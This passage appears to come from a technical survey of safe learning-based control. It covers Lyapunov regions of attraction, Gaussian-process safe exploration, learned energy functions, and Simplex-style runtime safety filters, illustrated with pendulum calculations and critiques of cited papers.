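The methods so far need a model of the dynamics, or at least a bound on the model's errors. A learning controller starts with a model that is wrong by an unknown amount, and it can correct the model only by acting and observing the results. The problem is circular because the controller needs the dynamics to compute the region V(c), experiments to learn the dynamics, and the region to determine which experiments are safe. An experiment that leaves the region may have effects that a better model can't reverse, such as a pendulum falling.

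The usual solution is to start with a small region that is safe despite the poor model, experiment inside it, and use the data to certify a larger region.

### Before 2017: safe controllers and a fixed controller

In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) restricted the learner to switching between several controllers that were already safe. Berkenkamp and colleagues object that it is not clear how a designer would find such controllers.

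Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues (2016), in *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems*, needed only one controller that was safe near the goal. They kept the controller and the energy function fixed and learned how far the safe region extends. They wrote the closed loop as dx/dt = f(x) + g(x), where f is the known model and g is its unknown error. A Gaussian process, a statistical model described below, gives an estimate μ of g and a standard deviation σ at every state.

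The energy v changes at the rate ∇v·(f + g), which is linear in g, so the estimate and standard deviation of g give those of dv/dt. For example, let v = x² and f = −x. At x = 0.5, the slope of v is 1 and f is −0.5. If the error g is estimated there as 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the estimated rate is −0.4 with the same standard deviation. Even two standard deviations above the estimate, the rate is −0.3, so the energy almost certainly falls.

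The algorithm finds the largest threshold for which such an upper bound is negative, with a margin for the states between grid points. It then takes a measurement where σ is largest within the region, updates the model and repeats.

The test used a simulated pendulum with a motor too weak to recover it from more than 30 degrees. The initial model was linear, ignored friction and assumed a mass of 0.1 kilograms instead of the actual 0.15. A motor that can just hold the simulated pendulum at 30 degrees could, according to this model, hold it at 43. The region calculated from the model included states from which the pendulum would fall. After 100 measurements, the learned region lay inside the true region of attraction but was smaller than necessary, partly because of the margin for the grid.

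Because the controller never changed, the region could not grow beyond what that controller could stabilise. The 2017 method also improves the controller.

### A model with error bounds

The 2017 method models the system in discrete time as x_{t+1} = h(x_t, u_t) + g(x_t, u_t), where h is the known model and g is its error. The Gaussian process estimates g from noisy measurements of the next state. Its kernel function sets how strongly the errors at two state-action pairs are correlated, so a measurement at one pair also reduces the uncertainty at similar pairs.

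Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 before any data, and the learner makes one almost noise-free measurement. The standard deviation drops to 0.014 at a pair whose error has a correlation of 0.99 with the error at the measured pair, to 0.044 at a correlation of 0.9, and only to 0.087 at 0.5. Far from all data, the model's prediction returns to h and its standard deviation to 0.1.

Berkenkamp and colleagues' safety guarantee requires the true next state to be within βσ of the estimate, where β is a confidence factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, this bound must hold simultaneously for every state and action and after every measurement. Any statistical model that meets this requirement can be used.

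A Gaussian process meets it if g is smooth enough for the chosen kernel. The measure of smoothness is the norm of g in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, the space of functions that the kernel can build. If that norm is at most B, a suitable factor is

β = B + 4s√(γₙ + 1 + ln(1/δ)),

where s measures the size of the noise and γₙ is the most information that n experiments could provide about g. With B = 1, s = 0.1, γₙ = 20 and δ = 0.01, the factor is about 3.0.

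The weak point is B, which the designer has to supply before learning starts, even though g is unknown. If g is rougher than B allows, for example because friction changes abruptly when the pendulum starts to move, the error bounds may be too narrow where the learner relies on them.

### From error bounds to the largest certified region

In discrete time, the next energy v(f(x, u)) is generally not linear in the error g, so the step from state to energy needs a Lipschitz constant. If energy changes by at most L_v per unit of distance, the next energy lies in the interval

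v(μ(x, u)) ± L_v βσ(x, u),

where μ is now the predicted next state. Call the upper end U(x, u).

For example, if v = x² and x lies between −1 and 1, then L_v = 2. The known model is x + u, and the controller is u = −0.2x. At x = 0.5, the energy is 0.25. If the predicted next state is 0.4, the predicted next energy is 0.16. With σ = 0.02 and β = 2, the error bound on that energy is L_vβσ = 0.08, so the interval runs from 0.08 to 0.24. Its upper end is below 0.25, so the energy falls at this state if the bound holds.

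The computer can check only finitely many states, so the test includes the usual Lipschitz margin for the states in between. Theorem 2 requires

U(x, π(x)) < v(x) − Lτ, with L = L_v L_f(L_π + 1) + L_v,

at every grid point in V(c). Every state is within τ of a grid point, and L_f and L_π are the Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the controller. If all the grid points pass, V(c) is a region of attraction with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

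If L_f is 1.5 in the example, L is 5.6. With τ = 0.001, the upper end, 0.24, has to be below 0.2444, so the state passes. With τ = 0.01, the limit drops to 0.194 and the state fails. More data can make up for the coarser grid. If it reduces σ to 0.005, the upper end drops to 0.18 and the state passes again.

The threshold cₙ is the largest c that passes after n − 1 measurements. In theory, the algorithm searches over all permitted pairs of controller and threshold and keeps the one with the largest cₙ. New data can therefore enlarge the region by narrowing the error bounds or by allowing the algorithm to find a better controller.

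The theorem has two gaps. One is that it requires testing only the grid points inside V(c), although the grid point nearest to a state just inside the boundary may be outside. Testing every grid point within τ of the region closes this gap.

The other gap is near the goal, where a grid test with a margin always fails. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore cap the interval for the next energy at v(x) − Lτ in the initial safe set, so that the set counts as having passed. They state that the true next energy still lies in the interval. This is false wherever the cap is negative, which in the example with τ = 0.001 means |x| below 0.075. A separate proof near the goal can replace the cap, but it has to cover each new controller as well as the initial one.

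### Choosing the next experiment

The learner may try an action other than the controller's if the current state is in V(cₙ) and U(x, u) is at most cₙ. The next state is then still in the region, and the current controller can bring the system back to the goal.

Suppose cₙ is 0.36 in the example, so the region extends from −0.6 to 0.6. At x = 0.5 the controller would apply −0.1. The learner considers −0.05 instead, for which the predicted next state is 0.45 and σ is 0.035. The upper end for the next energy is 0.2025 + 0.14 = 0.3425. This experiment is allowed because 0.3425 is below cₙ, even though it is above the present energy of 0.25. An action of 0, with a predicted next state of 0.5 and σ = 0.04, is ruled out because its upper end is 0.41, which exceeds cₙ.

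The algorithm chooses the permitted pair with the widest interval for the next energy. The interval for −0.05 is 0.28 wide, compared with 0.16 for the controller's own action, so trying −0.05 is more informative. The algorithm drives the system to the chosen state, tries the action, records the next state and updates the model.

For the theoretical analysis, the algorithm also keeps the overlap of all the intervals it has calculated for each pair. The bounds can then only tighten, and a pair that was once safe stays safe. If two intervals for the same pair do not overlap, at least one is wrong, which is a sign that β is too small or that the model's assumptions do not hold.

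### What Theorems 3 and 4 promise

By Theorem 3, with probability at least 1 − δ, every V(cₙ) lies inside the true region of attraction of its controller. This probability covers the whole learning process, so the risk does not build up with each new region. The guarantee depends on the Lipschitz constants and error bounds being correct, but not on the learner choosing good experiments.

Theorem 4 also shows that every permitted experiment ends inside the true region of attraction. It further shows that, after a finite number of measurements, the learner can safely experiment with at least as many state-action pairs as an imaginary learner that starts from the same safe set, knows the next energy to within ε wherever it may experiment, and always finds the best permitted controller.

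This part needs stronger assumptions. The model error must have a norm of at most B, the learner must be able to reach any state in V(cₙ), and it must find the exact best controller, a search that Berkenkamp and colleagues call intractable. The energy function is also fixed. The imaginary learner extends its region using the same worst-case Lipschitz constants, so "full exploration" can still leave out much of the true region of attraction.

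Theorem 4's bound on the number of measurements is far too large for practical use. The printed formula also divides by L_v² where it should multiply. As printed, the bound would change if energy were measured in millijoules instead of joules. The 2016 version has the corresponding constant in the right place. With the correction, 100,000 safe pairs, two state variables, noise of 0.1, L_v = 2 and ε = 0.1 give a bound of more than 100 million measurements. The theorem therefore shows that exploration does not get stuck, but it does not predict how long exploration takes.

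### Fifty measurements on a pendulum

The experiment again used a simulated pendulum with a weak motor. The initial model assumed too little mass and no friction. The controller was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons each, and the energy function was the cost-to-go. An initial controller calculated from the wrong model was stable only in a small region and performed poorly.

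After 50 data points, the certified region had grown substantially and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The new controller also performed much better, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

Fifty measurements without a fall are weak evidence by themselves. Even if the experiments had been independent, a failure rate of nearly 6 per cent would produce such a run about one time in twenty. The comparison with the true region is more informative because it covers states the learner never visited. But the system had only two state variables, and the simulator supplied the exact state.

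To make the method practical, Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed β at 2, because the theoretical value was too cautious to learn from little data. A normally distributed error exceeds an upper bound of two standard deviations about 2.3 per cent of the time, so the decrease condition holds with high probability at any single state, but not necessarily at all states together. If a region contained 100 states with independent errors, the chance that none exceeded the bound would be about 10 per cent. The real chance is probably higher, because errors at neighbouring states are strongly correlated and the Lipschitz bound adds some caution, but the paper gives no figure. Theorem 3's joint guarantee therefore does not cover this experiment, although the paper describes the practical algorithm as keeping the safety guarantees.

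They also replaced the energy function's single Lipschitz constant with local ones. This made exploration much faster, and the guarantee still holds as long as each local constant is correct.

The practical algorithm lacks the exploration guarantee. It improves the controller by gradient descent on the cost, with a penalty for breaking the decrease condition, rather than searching for the controller with the largest region. It calculates cₙ only afterwards. If the region shrinks, the designer can return to the previous controller. The algorithm also tries only actions close to the controller's own, since distant actions rarely help enlarge the region.

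The grid calculations do not have to run in real time, because the last certified controller can operate the machine until they finish. But the number of grid points still limits the method to systems with few state variables.

### Reshaping the energy function

A fixed energy function v limits the safe region even when the learner knows the dynamics perfectly, because more data cannot change the shape of v's level sets. In *The Lyapunov Neural Network*, Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause (2018) therefore train v itself, so that one of its level sets follows the boundary of the true safe region.

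Their energy function is v(x) = ‖φ(x)‖², where φ is a neural network that outputs zero only at the goal. To ensure this, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix whose upper part has the form GᵀG + εI, with ε positive, so that only a zero input gives zero. The layers have no added constants, never reduce the number of dimensions, and use activation functions such as tanh that are zero only at zero. Because v is positive away from the goal whatever the weights, training only has to make v decrease along the system's trajectories.

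Training works like teaching a classifier to separate safe states from unsafe ones:

1. Find the largest threshold c for which the decrease test succeeds on the grid.
2. Pick states from a somewhat larger region, V(αc) with α above 1, and simulate each for a fixed number of steps.
3. Label a state safe if it starts or ends in V(c), because every trajectory from there converges to the goal.
4. Adjust the network to put the safe states below the energy level 1 and the others above it, with a heavy penalty wherever the energy rises at a safe state.
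5. Run the decrease test again for the new function and repeat.

The labels and the penalty only guide the shape of v. The certificate comes from the grid test, which the algorithm repeats after every change. A wrong label can therefore waste training time, but it cannot by itself make an unsafe region pass the test. Richards and colleagues do not guarantee that the region grows at every step or that it ever fills the true region. In their experiment, the certified threshold rose and fell as it approached 1. The decrease condition tended to fail near the goal, so they gave states there more weight.

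On a simulated pendulum with limited torque, a network with three layers of 64 neurons produced a region that covered most of the true one. This region was larger than both the ellipse from the linearised system and the region from a sixth-degree sum-of-squares polynomial. The comparison with the polynomial is biased towards the network, because the sum-of-squares method could not represent the torque limit and its designers therefore fitted v to a system without one.

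The experiment also used the true dynamics. Simulating states outside the certified region is harmless, but visiting them on a real pendulum might not be. For an unknown system, Richards and colleagues propose simulating with the Gaussian process's best estimate of the dynamics and using its error bounds in the grid test. That would combine a flexible region with the 2017 guarantee, but they did not test it.

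### A limit on expected cost

Some work in reinforcement learning uses the name "Lyapunov function" for a different guarantee. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2018) defines safety as keeping the expected total of a cost, such as the number of collisions, within a limit. At each state, its Lyapunov function ℓ is at least the immediate cost plus the expected value of ℓ at the next state. Adding up this inequality along a trajectory shows that the expected total cost is at most the value of ℓ at the starting state, so the controller is safe if that value is within the limit.

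The method constructs ℓ from the cost limit by linear programming, so nobody has to guess it. It then improves the controller while keeping it within the limit. For large problems with unknown dynamics, the paper includes versions that use learned approximations, and it tests them on a two-dimensional planning task.

The guarantee does not keep the system within a fixed set of states. Suppose ℓ starts at 0.1 and each run has a 10 per cent chance of ending in a collision, which has a cost of 1. The expected cost is 0.1, so a limit of 0.1 permits this controller. But when a collision occurs, ℓ jumps from 0.1 to 1, so the sublevel set {ℓ ≤ 0.1} is not invariant. Such a limit is better suited to costs the system can occasionally absorb, such as wear or delay, than to a fall that ends the experiment.

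### Staying close to recorded data

A learner can also avoid dangerous experiments by training on previously recorded data. The danger then arises at deployment, when the system may reach states the data do not cover, where the learned controller is unreliable. *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022) uses an energy function to keep the system in states where data are plentiful.

The starting point is a density model, which estimates how common each state-action pair is in the data. Let E be minus the logarithm of the density, so that rare pairs have high values. Choosing the most common action at each step can still lead to rare pairs later. Suppose a robot can turn left, where E is 1 now but later rises to 5, or right, where E stays at 2. If the robot compares only the densities of the first actions, it will turn left and end up in a part of the state space that is rare in the data.

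The Lyapunov density model also takes the future into account. In the form that Han, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment*, give, it is

G(x, u) = max{ E(x, u), γ × the average over next states x′ of min_{u′} G(x′, u′) }.

Without discounting (γ = 1) and with deterministic dynamics, G is the highest value of E on the best available path. G is 5 for left and 2 for right. If the controller always takes the action with the lowest G, G never rises, so the set where G is at most c is invariant and the density never falls below e^{−c}.

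This argument fails when γ is below 1. If γ is 0.99, a value of E = 10 that lies 100 steps ahead contributes only 3.7 to G now, so the region G ≤ 4 can contain states from which every path leads to that value. Han and colleagues use the discounted form but still claim that G never rises and that trajectories converge to an equilibrium. Neither claim follows from the discounted form. Convergence would not follow even without discounting, because G could stay constant forever.

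In practice the learner also has to estimate G from the data, and this estimate can be wrong where the data are sparse. *Lyapunov Density Models* includes a theoretical analysis of this problem.

Han and colleagues apply the idea, without changing any weights, to a transformer that has already learned to control a system from recorded data. Before it acts, the transformer uses a learned model of the dynamics to generate several imagined trajectories from the current starting state. The method picks the trajectory whose highest E is lowest. It places a short segment of that trajectory before the transformer's input as a prompt, an example that steers what the transformer does next. With this prompt, the transformer generates more imagined trajectories. The method picks the one that satisfies the energy condition at the most steps and takes the final prompt from it.

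They tested the method on 12 simulated tasks in which a robot must avoid hazards, and scaled the cost so that the limit was 1. Applied to a transformer trained with cost information, the method lowered the average cost from 1.18 to 0.895 and barely changed the reward, from 0.389 to 0.392. The number of tasks within the limit rose from three to nine, but the cost went up on three tasks. Another method, which imitates only the safe trajectories in the data, had a lower average cost of 0.602, but its reward was only 0.151.

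The method's results depend heavily on the data. It cut the rate of early failures from 20 to 10 per cent on a simulated humanoid with expert data, but every run on a one-legged hopper with medium-quality data failed with or without it.

Han and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that the chosen trajectory leaves the region, and the bound shrinks as the transformer generates more trajectories. But the bound applies only to the generated trajectory, so it does not cover a real robot that moves differently from the learned model.

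Familiar states are also not necessarily safe. The paper wrongly describes a high enough discounted visit count as sufficient to keep the cost within its limit. With γ = 0.99, a robot that stays in a hazard forever has a discounted visit count of 100. At a cost of 1 per step, its discounted cost is also 100. If the limit is 25, the robot easily meets the condition on visits, but its cost is four times the limit. As Han and colleagues explain, the method works in the tests because experts recorded much of the data and mostly avoided the hazards.

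### Models with the energy built in

All these methods learn a model or a controller and look for an energy function afterwards or alongside it. Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, build the energy into the model. Their network learns an internal state z that follows

dz/dt = (J − R)∇H(z) + Gu,

where H is a learned energy, u is an outside input such as a motor command, and J, R and G are learned matrices that may depend on z. The form of J ensures that it moves energy around without changing the total, while R can only remove energy. The energy therefore changes at the rate

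dH/dt = −∇HᵀR∇H + ∇HᵀGu.

H may have several valleys, one for each way the system can settle, but it rises without limit far from the origin, so its sublevel sets are bounded. The safe region is the connected piece of a sublevel set around the bottom of one valley. For each state on the region's boundary, take the rate at which R removes energy and the largest rate at which an input of size 1 can add it. The first rate divided by the second is the size of the largest input that cannot push the state out of the region. The smallest of these ratios over the boundary is the region's robustness radius.

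In the system dz/dt = −∇H + u with H = (z² − 1)²/4, the energy H has valleys at −1 and 1 and a ridge of height 0.25 between them. For regions around the valley at 1, the radius, meaning the size of input the region can withstand, rises from 0.18 at a threshold of 0.01 to 0.38 at 0.1, then falls to 0.14 at 0.24. It is small at both extremes because the slope is gentle near the bottom of the valley and near the top of the ridge. Betteti and colleagues observed the same loss of robustness near the ridge in their experiment with the Duffing oscillator, which also has two valleys.

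The table compares their models with an earlier energy-based network and with published results. Errors are comparable only within a row. Larger radii are better.

| System | Published error | Earlier network: error | Radius | New model: error | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silverbox circuit | 0.293 | 47.8 | 0.02 | 0.422 | 0.2 |
| Coupled electric drives | 0.054 | 0.217 | 0.03 | 0.064 | 0.6 |
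| Duffing oscillator | – | 0.254 | 0.0005 | 0.048 | 0.4 |
| Three-link pendulum | 0.051 | 0.276 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.2 |
| Small drone, 5 seconds | 1,364 | – | – | 369 | 0.06 |

The built-in energy function reduced accuracy somewhat on the first two systems but not on the others. The drone model has 12 dimensions and was trained on half-second flight segments. Over five seconds, its predictions stayed inside the certified region, while those of an unrestricted network left it after about two seconds. On a flight pattern absent from the training data, the unrestricted network was more accurate for the first half second, but its error then grew rapidly.

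A model with this structure would predict a bounded flight under small enough inputs even if the real drone were about to crash. Betteti and colleagues acknowledge that their certificates apply to the learned dynamics and not automatically to the physical system.

When an outside torque u acts on a hanging pendulum, its physical energy changes at the rate −bω² + ωu. Near a turning point ω is almost zero, so even a tiny push in the direction of motion adds more energy than friction removes. The physical energy therefore gives a robustness radius of zero for every threshold. The same holds for a Duffing oscillator with ordinary friction. A model that gives the oscillator a radius of 0.4 must use a different energy or contain damping that the real oscillator lacks.

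To apply the certificate to the real system, the designer needs a proven limit on the model's error. In the example with two valleys, if the real velocity may differ from the model's by up to 0.2, the radius of the region with threshold 0.1 falls from 0.38 to 0.18. If the difference may reach 0.4, the certificate no longer holds. The Gaussian process in the 2017 method provides such a limit, βσ, but only if the designer can justify the assumed smoothness bound B.

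## Using the region while the system runs

A region V(c) certified for one controller can also protect a system run by another. Safe exploration depends on this, since the learner tries an uncertain action only where a known controller can bring the system back. A deployed system can use the same test throughout its operation. The certified controller then serves as the backup, and the main controller may be an unverified neural network.

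At each step the network proposes an action u. A short program predicts the next state f(x, u) and calculates its energy v(f(x, u)). If this energy is at most c, the machine applies u. Otherwise it applies the backup action π(x).

Suppose the current state is in V(c). If the program permits the network's proposal, the next state is also in V(c), because the program has just checked it. If the program refuses the proposal, the backup controller acts instead, and by the invariance theorem it keeps the state in V(c) from any starting point in the region. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the machine never leaves V(c), however bad the network's proposals are, as long as the one-step predictions are correct and the certificate is valid.

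### Two steps of the balancing pendulum

In the balancing pendulum example, the threshold is 0.170, and the program predicts the next angle and speed by adding to each current value its rate of change times 0.05 seconds. The pendulum leans by 0.3 radians and is falling outwards at 0.1 radians per second, so v = 0.131. The network outputs a torque of 1.5, which would push the pendulum further over. The predicted angle is 0.305 and the predicted speed is 0.190, which gives v = 0.159. The program allows the torque because this is below 0.170, even though the energy rises.

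The network outputs 1.5 again. This time the predicted energy is 0.197, so the program rejects that output. The backup controller's formula, −3θ − 2ω, gives a torque of −1.29, which brings the energy down to 0.153. The pendulum is still moving outwards, but more slowly.

A simpler rule uses only the present state, not the proposal. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common version, which shrinks the region by a margin based on the fastest possible change of state and the length of a time step. With torques of up to 1.5, the pendulum's energy can rise by about 1.1 per second inside V(0.170), or 0.055 per step. The rule would therefore switch to the backup controller at 0.115, so the network would not have been in control at 0.131. This rule needs less computation, but it blocks harmless proposals along with dangerous ones.

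### Actions held between samples

The proof behind the 0.170 threshold assumes that the backup torque is updated continuously. A digital controller calculates the torque once per step and holds it while the state changes. Within V(0.170), the held torque can differ from the intended one by up to about 0.08 by the end of a 0.05-second step. This difference has the same effect as a gust of wind of that size, so the earlier formula for the lower limit on c, 1.12d², applies with d = 0.08. It gives 0.007, which is below 0.170, so V(0.170) is still invariant under the held backup torque. With steps of about 0.2 seconds, the difference could reach 0.39, and the bound would no longer prove invariance.

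The network's proposals need a margin too, because the prediction is approximate. The program updates the angle using the speed at the start of the step, but the torque changes that speed during the step. If the motor holds 1.5 from the first state in the example, the predicted next energy is 0.159 and the true value is 0.161. Inside V(0.170) this error is at most about 0.0027. The energy may also peak between two samples, and Takayama and colleagues warn that filters can ignore what happens there. For this pendulum the peak is at most 0.00015 above the higher of the two samples. Allowing a proposal only if its predicted energy is at most 0.167 covers both effects. A slower controller would need a much larger margin, because the main error grows with the square of the time step.

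### The Simplex architecture

Engineers were using this arrangement, called the Simplex architecture, long before neural controllers were common. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple backup controller, and a decision module that switches between them. According to Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, its original purpose was to let engineers safely upgrade running control systems. In two 1999 technical reports, Danbing Seto and Lui Sha showed how to calculate the switching region as an ellipsoid that satisfies the limits on states and actuators, and applied the method to an inverted pendulum. Sha's 2001 paper *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* made the idea widely known. Crenshaw (2008) describes the architecture more generally as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

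*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the classic design, in which the decision module lets any controller run while xᵀPx is below 1 and can switch to the backup near the boundary. This region is V(c) with P rescaled so that the threshold is 1. For systems that mix continuous motion with sudden jumps, Yang, Islam and colleagues find the region with barrier certificates instead.

A fixed ellipsoid takes little computation to check but can be much smaller than the set of states from which the backup controller would recover. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) narrows this gap for a wheeled robot that follows a path. The robot's state is its sideways distance from the path and its heading error. The method first certifies a core region, then adds states from which a computed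 bound shows that all possible trajectories lead into the core. The method repeats this for separate ranges of the system's parameters. While the robot runs, the decision module assembles the region for the current conditions, so it does not have to use the worst case across all conditions.

The module can also switch between several certified backup controllers, but switching too soon can undo the decrease in energy. Suppose each controller has its own energy function, which decays exponentially at a rate of at least 0.7 per second while that controller runs, and a switch can triple the energy. The energy can then take up to ln 3/0.7, or about 1.6 seconds, to return to its value before the switch. Jäger and colleagues therefore calculate dwell times, the minimum times between switches, as part of the design.

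They tested the system with a simple mathematical simulation, a detailed physics simulation and a physical robot whose main controller was a neural network trained to imitate examples. They report that the architecture kept the robot safe when they injected faults and shielded the network. A decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, which is less than a tenth of the control period. The worst case is about 150 times the average, so a designer who allowed only for typical timings would sometimes get a late decision.

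### Changing the action as little as possible

Replacing a torque of 1.5 with −1.29 is an abrupt correction. A safety filter instead applies the permitted action closest to the proposed one. In the pendulum's second step, the filter applies −0.10, the largest torque that keeps the next energy at or below 0.170. If the region has a valid discrete-time certificate, the backup action is permitted whenever the state is inside V(c), so the filter always has at least one action to choose from there.

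In continuous time, the usual constraint limits dv/dt or the rate of change of a barrier function. For most mechanical systems this rate is linear in the action, so finding the closest permitted action is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve quickly. Pandya, Wei and Liu (2023), in *Multimodal Safe Control for Human-Robot Interaction*, use such a filter for a simulated robot that does not know which of several goals a nearby person is heading for. Each possible goal gives a separate limit on the robot's action. Their method chooses the margins for these limits together, so that the total chance of breaking the constraint is at most 0.3 per cent. If every goal had the same cautious margin, a very unlikely goal could determine the robot's movements. The filter acts only when the safety index is at or above zero.

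Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, give an example simple enough to solve by hand. An object at position x moves at a velocity u that the controller sets directly. A wall stands at 1 metre, and the object should stay beyond 3 metres, but its main controller is trying to reach 0. The filtered velocity is

u = max{ −0.5x, −3(x − 3) }.

An object that starts at 10 metres follows its main controller until it reaches 3.6 metres, where the two expressions are equal. From there the filter slows it so that it approaches 3 metres without crossing that limit. An object that starts at 2 metres, which is already too close, moves away at 3 metres per second.

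The paper is mainly about what happens after such a breach. It adds a second, failsafe boundary and a constraint that acts like a spring, stiffening as the object approaches that boundary. The failsafe region stays invariant even if something has pushed the object out of the primary one. The paper's examples place no limit on the action, but a real brake can't supply unlimited force. Energy regions offer a more modest version of this. For the pendulum, the primary region could be V(0.170) and the failsafe V(0.271), which the designer certified with the motor at its torque limit.

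A filter restricts the other controller as little as possible, so a persistent controller can keep the system at the boundary. If the network's proposed torque stays at 1.5, the filter's next torques are −0.91, −0.86 and −0.81. The pendulum moves slowly along the edge of V(0.170) and approaches a steady lean of 0.369 radians, where a torque of −0.36 balances gravity. Even a slight outward gust would then push it out of the region.

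Blending the two actions can also soften the handover. Jäger and colleagues warn that blended controllers can cancel each other out or bring the system to rest at an unintended state. In the pendulum's second step, an equal blend of 1.5 and −1.29 gives 0.10, and the next energy is 0.173. Including a safe controller's action doesn't guarantee that the blend is safe, so the program has to check it like any other proposal.

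The share of steps on which a filter intervenes shows how much the main controller contributes. Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) report in *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* that, in their earlier work, a filter that enforced a Lyapunov decrease was active about 70 per cent of the time on robot arms with many joints. A machine can be safe with such frequent intervention but benefit little from its learned controller.

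### Changing the command or the plan

A reference governor changes the goal given to the certified controller without overriding the controller's actions. It moves the goal slowly when v is near the threshold. In the earlier example with an angle limit of 0.5, moving the goal from 0 straight to 0.3 put the resting state outside the new region. A governor can safely move the goal to 0.24 at once, because the energy measured from 0.24 is 0.072, just below the threshold of 0.073 for that goal. It can then move the goal to 0.3 once the energy measured from 0.3 has fallen below that goal's threshold of 0.043.

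Takayama and colleagues prefer this arrangement when a slower planner gives the commands, because the planner predicts how the certified loop will respond. A filter that changes the loop's actions makes those predictions wrong, while a governor leaves the loop and its certificate unchanged. Their design stays safe whatever the planner does, even if the command freezes, but it needs the planner to reach the goal. Their proof that it reaches the goal requires the planner's sampling period to be at least as long as the inner loop takes to settle, a condition they found too cautious in their energy-storage example.

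In model predictive control, the controller optimises a sequence of actions over a short horizon at each step and carries out only the first. The designer requires the last planned state to be in a terminal region, usually a V(c) for a simple backup controller. Otherwise, a plan that looks good over the horizon could lead to a state from which no permitted plan exists. If the model is exact, the rest of the old plan followed by one backup action is still a permitted plan at the next step, so the controller never runs out of permitted plans.

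A predictive controller that uses V(c) as its terminal region can start safely from some states outside V(c). For example, a pendulum at rest at 0.4 radians has an energy of 0.2, which puts it outside V(0.170). Four steps at a torque of −1.5 lower the predicted energy to 0.190, 0.180, 0.169 and 0.160, and the angle stays within its limit. A predictive controller with a four-step horizon and V(0.170) as its terminal region can therefore start from this state. The backup controller could also start there, but only under the separate certificate for V(0.271), which accounts for the motor reaching its torque limit.

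The region can also move along a planned trajectory and change size on the way. Let v(x, t) measure the energy relative to the planned state at time t, and let c(t) be the threshold at that time. The state stays within the moving region if, wherever v = c(t), the energy changes no faster than the threshold:

dv/dt ≤ dc/dt.

Under the balancing pendulum's backup controller, the energy in V(0.170) decays exponentially at a rate of at least 0.74 per second. The threshold can therefore shrink at the same rate, from 0.170 to about 0.04 in two seconds, and the state's energy will stay below it. Control engineers call a region whose threshold changes over time in this way a funnel.

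Tedrake's LQR-trees, which he introduced in 2009, cover a large set of states with such funnels. The algorithm starts with an ordinary region around the goal. It picks a random state outside the region, plans a trajectory from there into it, designs an LQR that follows the trajectory, and calculates a funnel that ends inside the region. Later trajectories may end in the original region or any existing funnel, so they branch out from the goal like a tree. While the machine runs, it finds a funnel that contains its state and follows the controllers to the goal. A chain of funnels can cover a weak pendulum's swing from hanging to upright, which a single ellipse cannot. However, every funnel needs a separate proof, and the machine has to search a library of controllers.

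### Faults in operation

The region protects a machine only if the parts that enforce it keep working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the decision module hangs, nothing blocks an unsafe command from that controller.

A late switch does less damage than no switch, but the pendulum's margin runs out within three steps. If the motor applies 1.5 at every step, the energy rises from 0.131 to 0.159, 0.197, 0.247 and 0.310. A switch at 0.159 is on time. One or two steps later, the pendulum is outside V(0.170) but still in V(0.271), so the backup controller should recover it. Three steps late, or 0.15 seconds, the state is outside both regions. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and Dey (2026) criticise existing designs for backup controllers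 because they set no real-time deadline for correcting a dangerous trajectory.

Late outputs are more likely when the controller is a neural network. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, explain that graphics processors and their software are designed for good average speed, so the time a network takes can vary widely. They run the network under Linux on one part of a chip, and put the sensors, motor commands, monitor and backup controller on another part that guarantees response times. If the network misses a deadline, the monitor switches to the backup.

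They used the arrangement on two physical machines and report that it handled unsafe behaviour by the learned components on both. On a Furuta pendulum, an inverted pendulum mounted on a rotating arm, an ellipsoid inside the backup controller's region of attraction sets the switching rule. On a rover, they replaced the ellipsoid with limits on speed and on the distance to obstacles, because it is hard to write equations that include every hazard the rover might meet. Such limits are practical, but without an invariance proof they do not guarantee that the rover can still stop.

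Another fault occurs when the machine no longer matches its model. Suppose wear reduces the pendulum motor's maximum torque from 1.5 to 1.2. The threshold depends on the square of the torque, so it should fall from 0.170 to 0.109. The program still uses 0.170, so it allows the first step of the example, which takes the pendulum to a state where the backup controller needs a torque of 1.29, more than the motor can now supply. The pendulum would recover from this state anyway, but the certificate no longer guarantees it.

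Comparing predicted states with measured ones can reveal such a change. In the example, the backup action should reduce the speed by 0.050 in one step, but the worn motor reduces it by only 0.045. However, the worn motor behaves exactly like a new one as long as no controller commands more than 1.2. A monitor that checks only gentle operation will miss the fault, so the designer also needs to test the full torque occasionally from a safe state. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha (2018) add an uncertainty monitor to the usual switching rule in a design called RSimplex. RSimplex can switch to a robust backup controller when the machine behaves unexpectedly, even if the state is still well inside the region.

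After certification, the network that proposes actions can be retrained without affecting the guarantee, because the proof doesn't depend on it. Simplex was designed for this kind of upgrade. But retraining the backup controller voids the certificate, even if the new version looks harmless. For example, suppose retraining changes the pendulum's backup controller from −3θ − 2ω to −1.5θ − 2ω. The new controller still brings the pendulum upright from small angles, but the energy v now rises at 0.32 radians and 0.18 radians per second, right beside the boundary of V(0.170). The designer has to find a new energy function, or at least a new threshold, before using the new controller as a backup. A retrained prediction model also needs a fresh check, because the margin for prediction errors depends on it.

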